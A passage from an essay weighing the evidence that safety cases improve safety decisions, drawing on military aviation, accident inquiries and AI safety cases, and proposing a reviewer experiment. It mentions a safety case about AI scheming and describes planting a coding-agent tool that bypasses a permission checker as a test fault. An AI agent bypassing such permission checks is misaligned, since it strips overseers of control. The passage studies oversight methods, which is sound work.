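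Popularity is no better as evidence that safety cases improve decisions. Feakins and colleagues report that, as of 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case drawn in Goal Structuring Notation. This shows that the notation is practical, or that the Ministry of Defence wanted it, but not how many crashes it prevented.

Accident inquiries provide far more detail, but they usually examine only cases where something went wrong. Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod aircraft fire could show how one safety case failed, but not how many fires other safety cases had prevented.

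Comparing accident rates would be the most direct test, but serious accidents are too rare for it to be practical. Suppose an industry has one every ten years on average, and safety cases would halve that rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 470 years of records with safety cases and another 470 without. Even with ten industries in each group, they would need 47 years of records from each industry. Industries also tend to adopt several reforms at once. The Piper Alpha inquiry recommended many changes besides safety cases, so even a clear fall in offshore accidents afterwards would not show that safety cases caused it.

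Most of the evidence from AI comes from small exercises. The outside review of DeepMind's scheming case and the trial with the invented robot company both suggest that an explicit argument helps critics find gaps. But neither exercise had a comparison group, so nobody knows whether the same people would have found the same gaps in an ordinary test report. The theoretical work has had little outside checking. Feakins and colleagues listed 13 documents on AI safety cases, from research papers to company policies, and noted that none of the work had been formally peer reviewed.

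Researchers could test reviewers' judgement without waiting for accidents by giving every reviewer the same evidence about the coding agent, with one planted fault, such as a tool that bypasses the permission checker. Half would receive the evidence as a safety case and half as an ordinary report. If the safety case raised the share of reviewers who noticed the fault from 40 to 60 percent, about 95 people in each group would be enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. The researchers should also include a version without the fault, because reviewers who reject everything would otherwise appear to be good at finding faults. A further group could receive the safety case together with an outsider's risk case. This would test Clymer and colleagues' proposal much better than the ministry's decision about a name does.
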